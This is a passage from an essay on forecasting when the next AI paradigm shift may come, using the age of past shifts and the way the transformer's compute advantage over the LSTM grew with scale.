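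The estimate is also proportional to the age of the last shift. If the reasoning models of 2024 were as important as the transformer, the last shift is two years old and the 25% point is eight months away. If the transformer became a shift only with ChatGPT in 2022, the 25% point is 16 months away. For an advance as important as deep learning, a starting date of 1989 would move the 25% point from about five years away to about twelve. Alexander's conclusion that a new paradigm could arrive soon holds for most of these dates, although the figure of three years changes with each of them.

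### Shifts that look small at first

Using the formula also requires someone to recognise a shift when it happens. In small experiments, the transformer's saving over the LSTM was only about eightfold. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted laws imply that this saving grows by a factor of about 1.57 a year if developers increase training compute fivefold each year. At that rate, it would take between five and six years to reach a hundredfold. An observer applying the fourth test could therefore call the transformer an improvement in its first year and a paradigm shift in its sixth.

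Researchers can look early for methods whose advantage grows with scale by comparing each one with the same older method at several scales. If a new design reduces the computation needed by a factor of 8 for small models, and by a factor of 29 with a hundred times as much computation, its advantage is growing as fast as the transformer's did. Both experiments can be inexpensive for a large company, but the pattern may not continue at larger scales.

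Even companies with the data centres to train a promising design at full scale would have to pick it out from all the other designs that show a modest advantage. A method later listed as a paradigm shift of 2025 or 2026 may already have been published as an ordinary improvement, but be used too little to have affected any trend.
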